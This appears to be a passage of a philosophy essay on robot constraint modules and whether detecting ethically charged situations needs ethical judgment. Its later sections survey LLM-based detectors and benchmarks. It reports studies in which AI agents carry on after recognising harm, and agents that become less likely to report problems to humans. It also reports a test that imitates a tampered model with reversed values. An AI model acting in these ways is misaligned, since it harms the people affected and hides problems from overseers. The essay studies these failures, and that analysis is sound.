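Amanda Sharkey proposes a broader restriction, arguing that the responsible choice is to keep robots out of situations that demand moral competence. In her view, these situations are ambiguous and have no single correct answer, so somebody has to understand the social context and use judgment. Her examples include killing people in war, looking after children, caring for older people, and tending bar, where a robot might have to decide whom to stop serving. She doesn't include an autopilot landing a plane, which only has to deal with its physical surroundings.

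Scheutz agrees with Sharkey that current robots lack moral competence, but he draws nearly the opposite conclusion. He thinks prohibiting autonomous robots is unrealistic, so engineers must build robots that can recognise and resolve morally charged situations. To Sharkey, there seems to be "an insurmountable gap" between what robots can do and what this would require.

Drawing Sharkey's boundary takes some of the same skill as detection, because somebody has to make the ethical judgment that classrooms and sickrooms give rise to situations that need moral competence. But this judgment is easier than the one the module would have to make. To keep a robot out of a classroom, we only need to know that such situations will come up there, not to recognise each one as it happens. The people who decide can also take their time, ask teachers and parents, and exclude doubtful cases. Sharkey argues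 that a robot's limitations are usually easy to identify without testing it, and that nobody needs to leave children with a robot nanny for long periods to find out that it is a bad idea.

Sharkey's proposal therefore avoids the dilemma by having humans make the judgment before the robot arrives, instead of relying on a module to detect these situations. The designers of fixed triggers also wanted humans to judge in advance, but Sharkey has people judge whole roles rather than write conditions for a machine to check.

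Sharkey would presumably still allow a vacuum cleaner and a warehouse robot, but Scheutz's examples show how both might hurt somebody. She could reply that these are safety problems engineers can solve without giving the robots moral competence. That seems right about the cat, but it is less convincing for the linen robot, which might have to choose between completing an urgent delivery and staying with the patient.

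If Scheutz is right that any ordinary situation can become morally charged, this could happen in any role near people. Barring robots from all those roles would exclude almost every useful robot. Sharkey doesn't want this, since she thinks robots can give people things they would otherwise go without. A patient who lives alone, for example, may not have a human carer to replace the robot.

The boundary therefore has to allow some risk, and how much is reasonable depends partly on who else is there. If nurses use the corridor all day, somebody will soon find a collapsed patient whatever the linen robot does, but at three in the morning the robot may be the only one there.

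## Whether detection already requires ethical judgment

The home-care robot's designers could stop listing conditions that a sensor can check and instead instruct the module to flag any plan that would destroy something the patient treasures or touch her without her consent. These instructions are short, and they would protect the cardigan. But according to the argument's third premise, a module that can follow them is itself an ethical reasoner.

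"Ethical reasoner" can mean a system that settles moral conflicts, such as one between a patient's safety and her wishes, or a system that only judges whether anything important is at stake. Designers who want to leave hard choices to humans would object to a module that settled conflicts but might not mind one that judged when to call somebody.

### Words that describe and evaluate at once

Bernard Williams introduced the term "thick concept" in 1985, and cruelty is a standard example. If we call an act cruel rather than just wrong, we not only condemn it but also indicate that somebody suffered. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thick Ethical Concepts* explains that Williams thought such concepts are both "guided by the world" and "action-guiding". Whether they apply depends on the facts, and if they do, that often gives somebody a reason to act.

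Many of the statements a constraint module needs seem to combine description with ethical judgment. Suppose a patient nods when a robot offers to wash her. A camera can detect the nod, but it is consent only if she understood the question and was free to refuse. If she is on a high dose of morphine, or a relative is standing over her and sighing, we have to decide how much confusion or pressure is too much for the nod to count as consent. Similarly, saying that a soldier has surrendered describes what he did with his rifle and his hands, and also implies that nobody may now shoot him.

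"Distress" is a less clear case. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy tentatively lists "painful" as a purely descriptive word, and "distressed" may be one too. If so, a machine might detect distress without evaluating anything. But the rules for care robots use conditions such as "highly distressed", and somebody has to decide how much distress justifies changing the plan.

Some philosophers have thought that a description can be enough to establish an evaluation. Philippa Foot argued that if a remark causes offence by indicating a lack of respect, we cannot consistently deny that it is rude. If she is right, a module could detect rudeness by checking for offence and disrespect. One problem is that no sensor detects disrespect. Another is that the same reasoning seems to take us from "this is an overt sexual display" to "this is lewd" and then to "this is bad in a way", yet many people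 accept the description without condemning anything. If a care home asked for a module that flagged indecent behaviour, the module's designers would have to decide whether two residents kissing in the lounge are doing anything wrong.

### McDowell's outsider

McDowell, who doubted that anyone could write moral knowledge down as rules, also denied that a thick concept's descriptive side is enough to apply it. He was attacking the view, which Croom, in *Thick Concepts, Non-Cognitivism, and Wittgenstein’s Rule-Following Considerations*, attributes to non-cognitivists, that people can master these concepts independently of evaluation. (Non-cognitivists think that moral statements mainly express attitudes, such as approval, and not beliefs.) In outline, his argument is:

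1. If we could split a thick concept into an evaluation and a description that covers exactly the same cases, somebody could learn which cases it covers without understanding the evaluation.
2. Nobody could learn this without understanding the evaluation.
3. So we can't split the concept in this way.

To support the second step, McDowell asks us to consider an outsider to a close-knit moral community who can't imagine seeing sex as its members do. He could memorise everything they have called lewd, but he wouldn't know whether the word applied to something new, and he wouldn't recognise his own mistakes.

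A module that uses only sensor conditions is in much the same position as the outsider. Its designers might give it a long list of cruel acts, such as slapping, taunting and withholding food. If a carer then puts a glass of water just beyond a patient's reach and leaves it there, the act has almost nothing physically in common with a slap.

Philosophers who accept McDowell's argument often explain such cases by saying that thick concepts are "shapeless", meaning that the things a concept covers share no similarity we could state in non-evaluative terms. If this is true, there is no hidden physical pattern of cruelty for a better sensor to find. But the claim is controversial. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that a non-evaluative description of the same things might exist even if nobody could find it by thinking about what the word means. People might discover one by investigating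 cruel acts, just as they discovered that water is H₂O by investigating water.

A module also doesn't need a description that matches the concept of cruelty perfectly. Shapelessness concerns every possible case of cruelty, but a robot that works in one bedroom will meet very few of them. A description that was right about nearly all of those might be good enough, even if it would fail badly in a royal court or a school playground. So even if McDowell's argument is sound, a detector that makes no evaluations could still be useful.

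A detector also doesn't need to share anyone's values. An anthropologist who disapproves of a community's sexual morality might learn to predict what its members will call lewd, as long as she understands why they care. McDowell's outsider fails because he lacks that understanding. A machine might therefore need some representation of what matters to people, even if nothing matters to the machine itself.

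### What separating the two parts would achieve

Other philosophers reply that the descriptive and evaluative parts of a thick concept are distinct. *Disentangling the Thick Concept Argument* describes a version of this view held by Charles Stevenson and Richard Hare. On their view, someone who calls a thing cruel says that it has certain descriptive qualities and expresses disapproval of it because of them. If this view is right, people could supply the disapproval in advance by writing a rule, and a constraint module would only have to check for the qualities.

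But even if the parts are distinct, the descriptive part might not be enough for detection. Stephan Burton suggested that "selfish" means something like "bad in a certain way because of some particular instance of putting oneself first". It may not be selfish to take a benefit for yourself when you could have given the same benefit to each of two other people, but it may be selfish if you could have given it to each of seven. To know which instances of putting oneself first are selfish, we need to know which are bad. Burton therefore offers a way to answer McDowell that doesn't help the designer of a fixed trigger.

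The descriptive part of a thick concept could still serve as a rough filter. Most philosophers accept that thick concepts have some descriptive conditions that a case must meet. An act can't be selfish, for instance, unless the person puts their own interests first in some way. A module that flagged every such act would miss no selfishness, but it would also flag acts that aren't selfish, such as a patient eating the last biscuit. A module could also flag every occasion on which the robot touches somebody and leave a human to work out which lacked consent. On a ward where robots wash and lift people all day, this filter would save the human very little work.

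### Judgments that come before the rules

Spiegel (2024), in *Criticizing Ethics According to Artificial Intelligence*, argues that a module like Arkin's drone governor has to classify a person or object before it can apply its coded rules, and that in many wars this classification can't simply follow an existing scheme. She concludes that an ethical AI would have to "make correct judgments in advance".

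Spiegel is right about the order, but a correct judgment needn't be an ethical one. She says herself that in some areas of medicine, such as radiology, machines already classify context-dependent cases better than most experts. Much may depend on whether a shadow on a scan is a tumour, but "tumour" isn't a thick concept. Some wartime classifications are similar, such as whether a man is carrying a rifle or a rake. Others are harder to separate from ethics. If a woman brings food to fighters, someone has to decide whether that counts as taking part in hostilities, and the answer affects whether soldiers may kill her.

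In *Embedded ethics*, Bonnemains, Saurel and Tessier (2018) tried to turn three ethical frameworks into formal models. They tested the models on a drone that can either shield some people from a threat, which would destroy it and end its mission, or continue its mission and let them die. The utilitarian model accepted only the rescue. The deontological model, which evaluates the nature of the act, accepted both options. The third model used the doctrine of double effect, which forbids using a harm as the means to a good result. It rejected the rescue because the destruction of the drone was what saved the people. Whether it accepted continuing the mission depended on which of two methods was used to compare the good results with the bad.

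The three models disagreed even though they received the same facts, and Bonnemains and colleagues acknowledge how subjective those facts were. People choose and calibrate the sensors. No list of facts about a situation can be complete, so people also have to select the ones that matter, label facts as positive or negative, and decide whether a type of act is good or bad in itself. Bonnemains and colleagues point out that people are likely to judge reporting a criminal differently from reporting somebody in 1945, though both involve reporting a person to the authorities.

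They partly avoided the problem of selection by including only facts that the machine's decision would change. This is a sensible non-ethical test, but it isn't enough for a robot in a home. Washing the cardigan would change its smell, its colour, the amount of water in the tank and the number of things on the chair. The test includes all four without identifying which one matters. It also can't take smell into account unless a designer has already thought to represent it.

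All this shows that people make ethical judgments when they build a module, but not that the module makes any when it runs. Somebody had to judge that hospitals deserve protection, but a program can check a map for hospitals without repeating that judgment. The third premise needs the stronger claim that a detector which misses few cases must make ethical judgments when it runs. Bonnemains and colleagues don't argue for that claim, and in a footnote they set aside how a machine could recognise that it faces a dilemma.

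### The nurse and the smoke alarm

Noticing that something may be wrong takes less judgment than working out what to do about it. Suppose an elderly man has agreed to an operation, but his daughter answered every question for him. A nurse may not know whether his agreement counts as consent or whether the surgeon should cancel, but she can still refer the case to the hospital's ethics committee because she thinks someone should look into it.

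If an ethical reasoner is something that settles moral conflicts, the nurse isn't acting as one, because she hasn't weighed the man's wishes against the benefits of the operation. A module that did what she did would also leave that weighing to humans.

But she has made an ethical judgment. Plenty of patients let their relatives do the talking because they are tired or hard of hearing. She picked this man out because his silence looked like the result of pressure, and she thinks it would be wrong to operate on someone who had been pressured into it. She also had to judge that the case was important enough to refer, since something *may* be at stake with almost every patient, and referring them all would not show the committee which cases needed its attention.

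Some referrals need no ethical judgment from the person making them. If the hospital requires staff to refer every disagreement between a family and the doctors about ending treatment, a clerk could identify these cases from the records, because the people who wrote the policy have already done the ethical thinking. But the clerk would miss the case of the man whose daughter spoke for him, because nobody disagreed.

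A smoke alarm misses few fires, though it makes no ethical judgments. It can't distinguish a burning mattress from burnt toast, but it alerts people who can. It works because most house fires produce smoke, so checking for that one condition detects many kinds of fire, including many with causes the manufacturer never considered.

In *Critiquing the Reasons for Making Artificial Moral Agents*, Aimee van Wynsberghe and Scott Robbins (2018) describe a more sophisticated system of this sort, called Corti. It analyzes emergency calls for patterns in breathing and speech that are associated with heart attacks, then passes the result to the operator, who decides what to do. A system can estimate the risk of a heart attack without understanding why it matters so much to the person having it.

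The nurse and the alarm support different conclusions because they detect different things. When an ethically significant situation has a reliable physical sign, as falls, fires and heart attacks do, a detector can miss few cases even if it makes no ethical judgments. Pressure from a relative has no such sign. Neither does the importance of a cardigan to a patient, which may not show physically until the patient finds that someone has washed it.

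### One reasoner for each ethical feature

A designer could build a separate detector for each kind of ethical problem. Dennis and Fisher do something like this with evidence components they call "evidential reasoners". Above these is an "ethical arbiter", which serves as the rule layer. They claim that this allows "some separation of concerns". The arbiter handles conflicts between features and can explain its verdicts, and engineers can verify it separately from the accuracy of the evidence.

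If the reasoners reported only plain facts, all the ethical judgment would be in the arbiter, where people could read it. Dennis and Fisher's example suggests that this won't always be possible. They imagine a home-support robot that checks whether a smoker knows the risks and, if he does, lets him smoke. The reasoner for autonomy would have to report whether he is sufficiently informed. Suppose he knows that smoking kills people but is sure that it won't kill him. The arbiter can't decide whether that counts as sufficiently informed, because it receives only the reasoner's answer.

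The reasoners also depend on one another. If the robot opens the bathroom door while the patient is undressed, the privacy reasoner should normally report an intrusion, but there may be none if she has just called for help. So the privacy reasoner has to take account of consent and danger, which other reasoners handle. It could instead report only that the robot is entering an occupied bathroom and leave the exceptions to the arbiter. But then somebody would have to list all the exceptions, and such lists miss cases.

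Some of the weighing may also happen below the arbiter. Suppose the privacy reasoner rates a plan's harm as 3 and the safety reasoner rates it as 2. The arbiter can compare these numbers only if a 3 for privacy is as bad as a 3 for safety, so whoever set the two scales has already made part of the decision. Dennis and Fisher acknowledge that researchers don't yet understand what makes a suitable ethical feature, or how far reports about features need to include severity and uncertainty. One system they surveyed uses both "good" and "readiness" as features, and "readiness" mostly means battery charge.

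The architecture separates engineering tasks without separating facts from ethics. The engineering separation is still useful, because a team could replace a poor privacy reasoner without changing the arbiter and would know where to look for the judgments about privacy. But the arbiter receives nothing about a feature that has no reasoner, so a module with excellent reasoners for safety, privacy and autonomy might still let the robot break a promise.

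### Safe machines or moral machines

If good detection requires ethical judgment in some settings, that may not be a defect, though van Wynsberghe and Robbins think it would be, at least in products. They want machines that are safe and reliable but do no moral reasoning, and they call for a moratorium on selling robots that supposedly have ethical reasoning skills.

Their main point is that a machine can be in a morally charged situation without having a moral role. A therapy dog in a care home needs training so that it doesn't hurt anybody, but nobody expects it to reason about ethics. A heart monitor in intensive care makes none of the life-and-death decisions around it. They argue that Scheutz's view that robots need moral competence if they could harm people would extend to kettles and alarm clocks. For dangerous machines, they prefer ordinary precautions, such as putting guards on lawnmowers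 and sensors on lift doors, and not using chainsaws in nurseries.

Formosa and Ryan, in *Making Moral Machines*, agree about the kettles. A toaster should be safe and nothing more. But they call the choice between safety and morality a "false dichotomy" and describe three sorts of case in which safety isn't enough:

- **Failing to help.** A safe robot won't push anybody into a river, but it also won't rescue somebody who falls in.
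- **One person's safety against another's.** A robotic triage nurse may have too little medicine for everybody who needs it.
- **Safety against other values.** A robot that cared only about safety would try to make a patient take her medication even if she had decided not to.

They think machines should make moral judgments in such cases only when leaving those judgments to humans is impossible, too slow or otherwise inappropriate.

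The two sides draw opposite lessons from an example of a car with a breathalyser. A woman has been drinking at home, her partner attacks her, and she runs to the car, but the breathalyser detects alcohol and the engine won't start. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins use this to show how hard it is to know what a machine should do. Formosa and Ryan answer that the ordinary car is no better, because it can't consider any of the ethical issues.

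The breathalyser is in effect a constraint module with a fixed trigger. It works correctly but doesn't detect the domestic violence, which is the most important fact about the situation. This is good evidence for Formosa and Ryan's claim that leaving out ethical reasoning doesn't remove ethical consequences. It doesn't show that a car could detect domestic violence. A car designed to do so might also start for a drunk driver who faked distress. A button that overrode the lock and called the police might help the woman more than either design, though drunk drivers who weren't in danger could use it too.

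Formosa and Ryan also say that Corti isn't a moral agent, because it only advises people. So both sides would presumably accept a detector that passes cases to a human. They disagree about machines that act on their own judgment, and most of Formosa and Ryan's examples concern machines that have no time to ask. A robot holding a cardigan, unlike a self-driving car about to crash, can wait to ask until the patient wakes up.

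Other researchers haven't settled the matter. *Artificial Moral Agents*, by Reiter, Norman and colleagues, reviewed ten papers on such machines. Only one, by Formosa and Ryan, openly advocated developing them. Two opposed it, one by van Wynsberghe and Robbins and the other by Amanda Sharkey, and the remaining seven were neutral. A single reviewer chose the ten papers, so the count isn't a survey of the field.

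If a constraint module needs ethical judgment, it may lose part of its appeal, which was that it could be small enough for people to read and test. To recognise treasured belongings, a module needs a lot of information about the patient's marriage, her habits and what people generally keep. It may end up as large and as hard to understand as the base controller it is supposed to check.

### Checking the checker

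If the module can judge what matters, it may not need to be separate, because its designers could give the same ability to the base controller and leave the module out.

One answer is that a separate module works like a second opinion. Arkin's drone governor doesn't propose attacks, so it can assess a proposal without also having the goal of destroying the target. The home-care robot's base controller is designed to finish the laundry, and a system trained to finish tasks may learn to treat doubtful cases as acceptable. The module isn't rewarded for finishing the laundry, so it lacks that incentive.

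A constraint module is most useful when its errors differ from those of the base controller. Suppose each misses one in ten ethically significant situations. If their errors are independent, both miss only one in a hundred. If they miss exactly the same situations, both still miss one in ten, so the module doesn't improve detection. Independence is hard to achieve if both use the same cameras or similar models.

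There is also a risk of an infinite regress. If we can't trust the base controller's ethical judgment without a module to check it, it seems we also can't trust the module's judgment without another module to check that, and so on. A module that only compared a sound level with a number would avoid this, because people could test it thoroughly themselves. The more judgment the module's task requires, the less thoroughly people can test it.

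The regress would be fatal if every judgment had to be checked before anyone could rely on it, but people don't apply that standard elsewhere. A pharmacist checks a doctor's prescription, and usually nobody checks the pharmacist's check. The hospital accepts this because the pharmacist catches many errors, and because each further check takes time and produces its own false alarms. At some point, adding another checker does more harm than good. If any one checker can stop a robot, and each wrongly flags 5 per cent of harmless plans independently of the others, two checkers will stop about 10 per cent of harmless plans and three about 14 per cent.

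The regress means that a module can't be the final reason to trust a robot. People who rely on the last checker need evidence about it from outside the system, such as its record on cases that humans have judged. If they could gather equally good evidence about the base controller, the argument for a separate module would depend mainly on whether the two make different mistakes.

### Whether there are only two options

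The argument assumes that a detector uses either fixed non-ethical criteria or ethical judgment. In practice, detectors seem to vary in how much ethical judgment they need. Measuring a sound level requires none from the module. Predicting an injury requires a little if the module has to decide what counts as one. Deciding whether a patient has consented requires more, and deciding whether she would mind losing a cardigan may require a good understanding of what people care about.

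Like Moor, Formosa and Ryan allow for marginal cases between implicit and explicit ethical agents. They describe a spectrum of explicit reasoners, from those that handle moral problems in one narrow area to those that could handle almost any. They set a low standard for the narrow end, counting a car that swerves into the lane with fewer pedestrians, on the grounds that this maximises happiness, as making an explicit moral judgment. If that is all ethical reasoning takes, the third premise is easy to accept, but it is also much less worrying, because people could read and test the car's rule quickly.

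If the ethical judgment that detection requires is a matter of degree, designers face a trade-off rather than a dilemma. They can weigh how many misses a bit more judgment would prevent against how much harder it would make the module to inspect. Checking a few physical conditions may be enough for a linen robot in a busy corridor, but it almost certainly isn't for a robot that spends every day with a grieving widow.

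Somebody outside the module can also supply the judgment while the robot is working. The patient could tie a ribbon to anything she wants the robot to leave alone. The module would then only need to detect ribbons, a fixed task that requires no ethical judgment, and it would protect the cardigan because the patient had judged it worth protecting. It would miss whatever she forgot to mark, and a patient with dementia might forget a lot, but it would cover things that no designer could have listed.

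A learned detector doesn't fit fully into either option. Nobody wrote its criterion, so it isn't limited to conditions that its designers thought of. Formosa and Ryan say that a neural network trained on ethical data could count as an explicit ethical reasoner. But such a network might have learned to respond to the wording or appearance of the cases that people happened to label, and its criterion would then be a non-ethical one that nobody had chosen.

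## Detectors that learn from examples, including language models

A learned detector gets its criterion from training examples, so nobody has to write down the conditions that trigger it. Some learned detectors are small programs trained on a few thousand labelled sentences. Others are general-purpose language models that compare a proposed action with a written standard.

### From examples to a flag

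To build a small detector, people label a set of cases, for instance as acceptable or unacceptable, and a training program adjusts the detector until its outputs match the labels as closely as possible. Let yᵢ be 1 if people labelled case i unacceptable and 0 if they labelled it acceptable, and let pᵢ be the probability of "unacceptable" that the detector gives it. Training typically reduces the average over all cases of:

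−[yᵢ log pᵢ + (1 − yᵢ) log(1 − pᵢ)]

This quantity, called the loss, is close to zero when the detector gives the right label a high probability and very large when it gives that label a probability near zero.

A designer who uses a general-purpose language model can skip this step, because the model has already learned from an enormous amount of text. The designer puts a written standard and a description of the situation in the model's prompt, then asks whether the proposed action violates the standard.

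Both kinds of detector can produce a score, such as a probability between 0 and 1. The module flags the situation when the score reaches a threshold that people have chosen.

Delphi, a system from 2021, gave moral verdicts on short descriptions of conduct. Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2025) say in *Discerning What Matters* that Delphi modelled common ethical intuitions well but lacked the deeper competence that ethical reasoning requires.

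Suppose the home-care robot manages the patient's calendar, and her husband has recently died. The robot drafts her this message: "Happy anniversary! Shall I book your usual table for two?" The message doesn't involve medication or medical data, and the patient isn't distressed when the robot drafts it, so none of the robot's listed triggers applies. A language model might flag the message if its prompt contained the draft, a note of the husband's death and an instruction to flag anything likely to hurt her. People have written a great deal about grief and anniversaries, so the model could connect the two without a rule about either. If it gave the message a score of 0.9 and the threshold was 0.5, the module would hold the message back.

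The flag depends on the note about the husband's death. Without that note, the message is just a friendly reminder. A language model can make a list of conditions unnecessary, but it still needs the relevant facts.

### The neuro-symbolic governor for robot arms

The robot-arm governor that Aueawatthanaphisut and Aueawatthanaphisut presented in March 2026 uses a small detector trained on labelled cases. They call it "neuro-symbolic", meaning it combines a neural network with explicit rules.

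The network is the small language model DistilBERT, which the developers trained further on written accounts of everyday conduct from a dataset called ETHICS. The governor gives it a description of the robot's next task, and it returns a probability p that the task is unsafe. A fixed formula then turns p into a risk score:

R = 0.6p + 0.2(1 − m) + 0.2V

Here m is the larger of p and 1 − p, so 1 − m measures how unsure the network is. V is the variance of the two probabilities. The arm moves to its safe pose if R reaches the threshold.

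The formula's extra terms, which seem to account for the network's uncertainty, make no practical difference. There are only two classes, so every term is a function of p, and R always rises when p rises. The extra terms therefore can't change which of two tasks counts as riskier, and any threshold for R can be replaced by a threshold for p that stops the same tasks. For example, R reaches 0.4 exactly when p reaches 0.5.

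The network therefore estimates how risky each task is, and the rules only set the limit on acceptable risk. The developers also mention symbolic reasoning about obligations, but their published algorithm contains only the formula and the threshold. People can read that part quickly, but it doesn't explain why the network rated a task unsafe.

The governor missed about a third of the unacceptable cases in its main test, and those cases probably had nothing to do with robots. *Decomposed Trust* (2025), which used the same dataset to test other models, reports that the dataset's commonsense part has 13,910 training texts. The governor's developers set aside 20 per cent of their data for testing, and their results cover 2,782 cases, exactly 20 per cent of 13,910, which suggests that the test cases came from that part. They also tried the governor on descriptions of simulated robot-arm tasks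 and report that tasks involving potential physical harm consistently got high risk scores, but they give no error rates for the robot-arm tasks.

The developers also recognise that the network overfitted, which means that it memorised its training cases instead of learning something that applies to new ones. Its loss on the training cases fell from about 0.62 to below 0.05, but its loss on the cases set aside rose from about 0.55 to nearly 1.75. The developers' claim that this is consistent with a conservative safety filter is hard to accept, because such a filter should produce mostly false alarms, and this one missed a larger share of the unacceptable cases than it wrongly flagged of the acceptable ones. The rising loss also suggests that the network was often confident when it was wrong, so a measure of its uncertainty would give little warning of its errors.

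Better training might fix the overfitting, but the governor would still receive only a description of the task. "Hand the mug to the patient" gets the same score whether the tea in it is lukewarm or scalding. The developers intend other controllers to handle such physical hazards, and list cameras and proximity sensors as future work.

### Robot constitutions

In *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety*, Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) test the alternative, a general-purpose model with a written standard. They put a set of rules in ordinary language, such as "I should avoid harming living things", at the start of the model's prompt, and call these rules a constitution.

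People can write a constitution by hand, but the team also generated constitutions automatically:

1. A model looks at an ordinary photo of a home or office and suggests a change that would make the scene riskier, such as adding a small child next to the robot.
2. An image generator makes the change.
3. A model writes instructions that a robot might receive in the new scene, some desirable and some not, along with rules that would rule out the undesirable ones.
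4. A program merges the rules, adding each one only if the constitution doesn't already cover it and it doesn't create an ethical conflict.
5. A model invents a case in which a rule gives the wrong result, amends the rule to cover the case, and repeats this until it finds no more such cases.

The last step resembles the consultation that Townsend and colleagues recommend for SLEEC rules, with a language model in place of the users, carers and lawyers. It has the same weakness, since it can end when the model finds no more problems even though some remain.

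The team tested the constitutions on a benchmark called ASIMOV. The model received a situation and an instruction, sometimes with an image, and judged whether the instruction violated the constitution. The team then compared its answers with people's judgments about whether the instruction was undesirable. They also ran a second version of the test, in which the prompt told the model to reverse its own sense of good and bad but still to obey the constitution. This imitated a model that somebody had tampered with. These are some of the results for the model Gemini 1.5 Pro:

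| Constitution | Length in characters | Agreement with people | Agreement when the model's values were reversed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0 | 83.6% | 33.6% |
| Two lines based on the idea of a good person, amended once | 929 | 88.8% | 61.3% |
| 128 lines, amended ten times | 297,982 | 87.7% | 80.9% |

The paper's headline figure of 84.3 per cent is the average of the last two numbers in the bottom row. In the ordinary test, two lines worked slightly better than a document the length of a short novel. The model could evidently identify what people find undesirable fairly well without the additional rules, which didn't improve its results.

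The long constitution worked much better when the model's values were reversed. Sermanet and colleagues suggest this is because specific rules need less interpretation. A model can tell whether an instruction breaks the rule "Do not exit the fenced area" without any view about what is good, so such a rule is in effect a fixed trigger written in English. A designer can therefore make a constitution general and rely on the model's ethical judgment, or make it specific and accept a long list that few people will read. The comparison with no constitution is less exact, because there the team asked the model whether the instruction was undesirable, which they consider a more ambiguous question.

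The team also had a model check instructions against live video. They calculated a violation score from the probabilities the model gave to the answers "true" and "false". An instruction to cut a banana scored 0 per cent, and an instruction to use the knife on somebody's hand scored 92 per cent. On another occasion, though, the model rejected cutting a banana, with the explanation that bananas are fragile. It also rejected cutting an egg, with the explanation that an egg is a living thing. The team counts the banana response as a failure of common sense but not the egg response, because people disagree about eggs.

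Sermanet and colleagues conclude that no constitution can cover every case, so the model's common sense has to fill the gaps. They sketch a "safety brain", an independent component that would check the main model's instructions before the robot carried them out. This would be a constraint module in the sense used here, but they haven't built the complete system.

### From written scenes to video

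A written scene is easier to judge than a real one because its author has already decided what to mention. One item in ASIMOV-2.0, a later version of the benchmark, describes a three-year-old with a pill in his mouth from his grandmother's pill case, but a robot in the kitchen would first have to notice the pill.

Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?*, measured how much difference this makes, using 319 written scenes and 287 short generated videos based on injury reports from American hospitals. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1 averaged 92.3 per cent accuracy when choosing the most likely injury in a written scene from four options. GPT-5's accuracy in recognising risks was 40 per cent lower on videos than on text, and Claude Opus 4.1's was 27 per cent lower, while Gemini 2.5 Pro's fell only modestly. These models are now more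 than a year old, and newer ones may have narrowed the gap.

The models also had to predict the last moment at which a robot could have prevented the injury. Gemini 2.5 Pro's predictions were off by 0.75 seconds on average and within half a second of the human answer in 56 per cent of the videos. Half a second can matter a great deal when a child is putting something in his mouth, because a flag that comes too late doesn't prevent the injury.

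The smaller, faster models that a robot could most easily run on its own hardware generally did worse. GPT-5-mini's accuracy in recognising risks described in writing was 20 per cent below GPT-5's. A designer might have to sacrifice accuracy to get a detector that responds in time.

### Tests that announce the problem

Most tests of language models' ethical abilities hint that a case is ethically significant. Some describe a dilemma and ask for a verdict, and others ask the model to list the ethical features of a case. The question "Which of these injuries is most likely?" gives a similar hint, because it reveals that somebody may get hurt.

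A language model's verdict can change with the wording of a situation. Libert, Prinzhorn and Henselmans (2026), in *Moral Competence Before Moral Content*, gave nine leading models three dilemmas. In one, an agent that monitors an industrial site detects a developing chemical leak. Its instructions are to wait for a legal review, but the evidence suggests that waiting will lead to a harmful spill. The researchers wrote five versions of each dilemma with the same facts and numbers, and ran each version 100 times at each of five levels of severity. In the most extreme case, changing only the wording shifted how often a model chose a particular action by 99 percentage points, from almost never to almost every time.

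*The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026) reports smaller effects in everyday dilemmas. Small changes in wording made little difference, but changing the point of view or the answer format changed whom the models blamed, mostly in borderline cases. *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?* (2026) reports cases in which irrelevant text in the prompt led models to behave immorally.

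These results are more about models' decisions than about detection. A model that closes the valve and one that waits for the lawyers may both have detected the danger. But the results are a warning to designers who want the module to block actions based on a model's verdict, because that verdict may depend on how the evidence layer happens to phrase the situation.

A 2025 study by Kilov and colleagues is more relevant to detection because it tested whether models could pick out the morally relevant features of a case. The researchers first gave six models and members of the public 12 cases from published research, and 590 raters compared the answers in pairs. Four of the six models did significantly better than the public at identifying the features.

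The researchers suspected that the cases made this too easy. Published cases usually leave out irrelevant details and use loaded words such as "steal", which make it obvious what is at stake. So they wrote 12 new cases without such language and surrounded the important features with irrelevant detail. This time three of the models did significantly worse than the public and none did better. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had the largest drop. The researchers estimated that raters would prefer its list to the public's about 53 per cent of the time in the first experiment and about 41 per cent in the second.

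This decline is real but limited, and the comparison put the models at a disadvantage because the researchers used only the best of several human answers for each case. They also acknowledge that differences in style may have influenced the raters, and that 12 cases, mostly about personal relationships, can't represent all of morality. Professional philosophers did no better than the public on the new cases, which may mean either that the public answered well or that the raters weren't looking for what philosophers provide.

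A year later, several of the same researchers reached a more optimistic conclusion. In their 2026 paper on moral sensitivity, Kilov and colleagues gave eight newer models, including GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and Claude Opus 4.6, 1,000 short cases with and without distractions. The distractions were emotional stories, irrelevant details and unrelated chat histories. Each model listed the morally relevant features, and a program scored how similar in meaning its lists for the same case were, with 1 as the highest possible score. Each model's average was between 0.80 and 0.86, compared with 0.57 to 0.69 for lists about completely unrelated cases. The distractions often changed how many features a model listed, but apparently not what the list was about.

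This shows that the models were consistent but not that they were right, because a model that overlooked the same feature with and without the distractions would lose no points. The researchers point out that a model that gave the same generic list every time would get a perfect score. They relied on earlier work to show that models do well on the versions without distractions. Every case also had moral content, so the test couldn't identify a model that finds moral problems everywhere.

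These tests alert the model to the ethical problem, but that may not matter much for a constraint module, because its prompt can instruct the model to look for ethical problems in every action the robot proposes. A base controller's instructions, by contrast, are usually about the task.

### Tests that leave the problem for the model to notice

*Your AI Travel Agent Would Book You a Bullfight* (2026) tests whether models avoid options that exploit animals when nobody mentions ethics. A model receives booking tools and a traveller's request that doesn't mention animal welfare, and the option that best fits the request involves exploiting animals. Across the 13 scenarios, an agent that chose at random would avoid such options 65 per cent of the time. Every leading model tested avoided them less often.

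The models may have detected the animals but prioritised the traveller's wishes, a choice some people would agree with. Still, the result suggests that we can't count on an agent to raise an ethical problem while it is carrying out a task.

*SEAM* (2026) comes closer to separating whether an agent notices a harm from whether it acts on what it noticed. It gives agents that operate a computer harmless-sounding instructions, and the harm becomes apparent only on the screen as the agent works. According to server logs, the agents had generally opened the page with the decisive fact before they went ahead. They also recognised the harm, but this didn't reliably stop them. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of research on such agents, calls this a "knowing-doing gap" and concludes that it widens sharply when models work as agents.

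This gap is a good argument for a separate module. If an agent recognises a harm and carries on anyway, better recognition won't help, but a module could use that recognition to block the action.

The module would still need suitable training. *Avalon-M1* (2026) trained groups of agents by rewarding them collectively. Throughout training, the agents kept recognising problems such as an unsafe product, with one late exception, and they refused to approve it. But in two of three scenarios about oversight, they became less likely to report the problem to humans. This may be because training never rewarded them for reporting to anyone outside the group, though the experiments don't establish it. A detector trained on the same rewards as the agent it watches might also recognise problems without reporting them.

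### Monitoring a software agent's whole session

A software agent may take thousands of steps over several days, and the ethical importance of a step can depend on all the others. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) describes a monitor for this situation.

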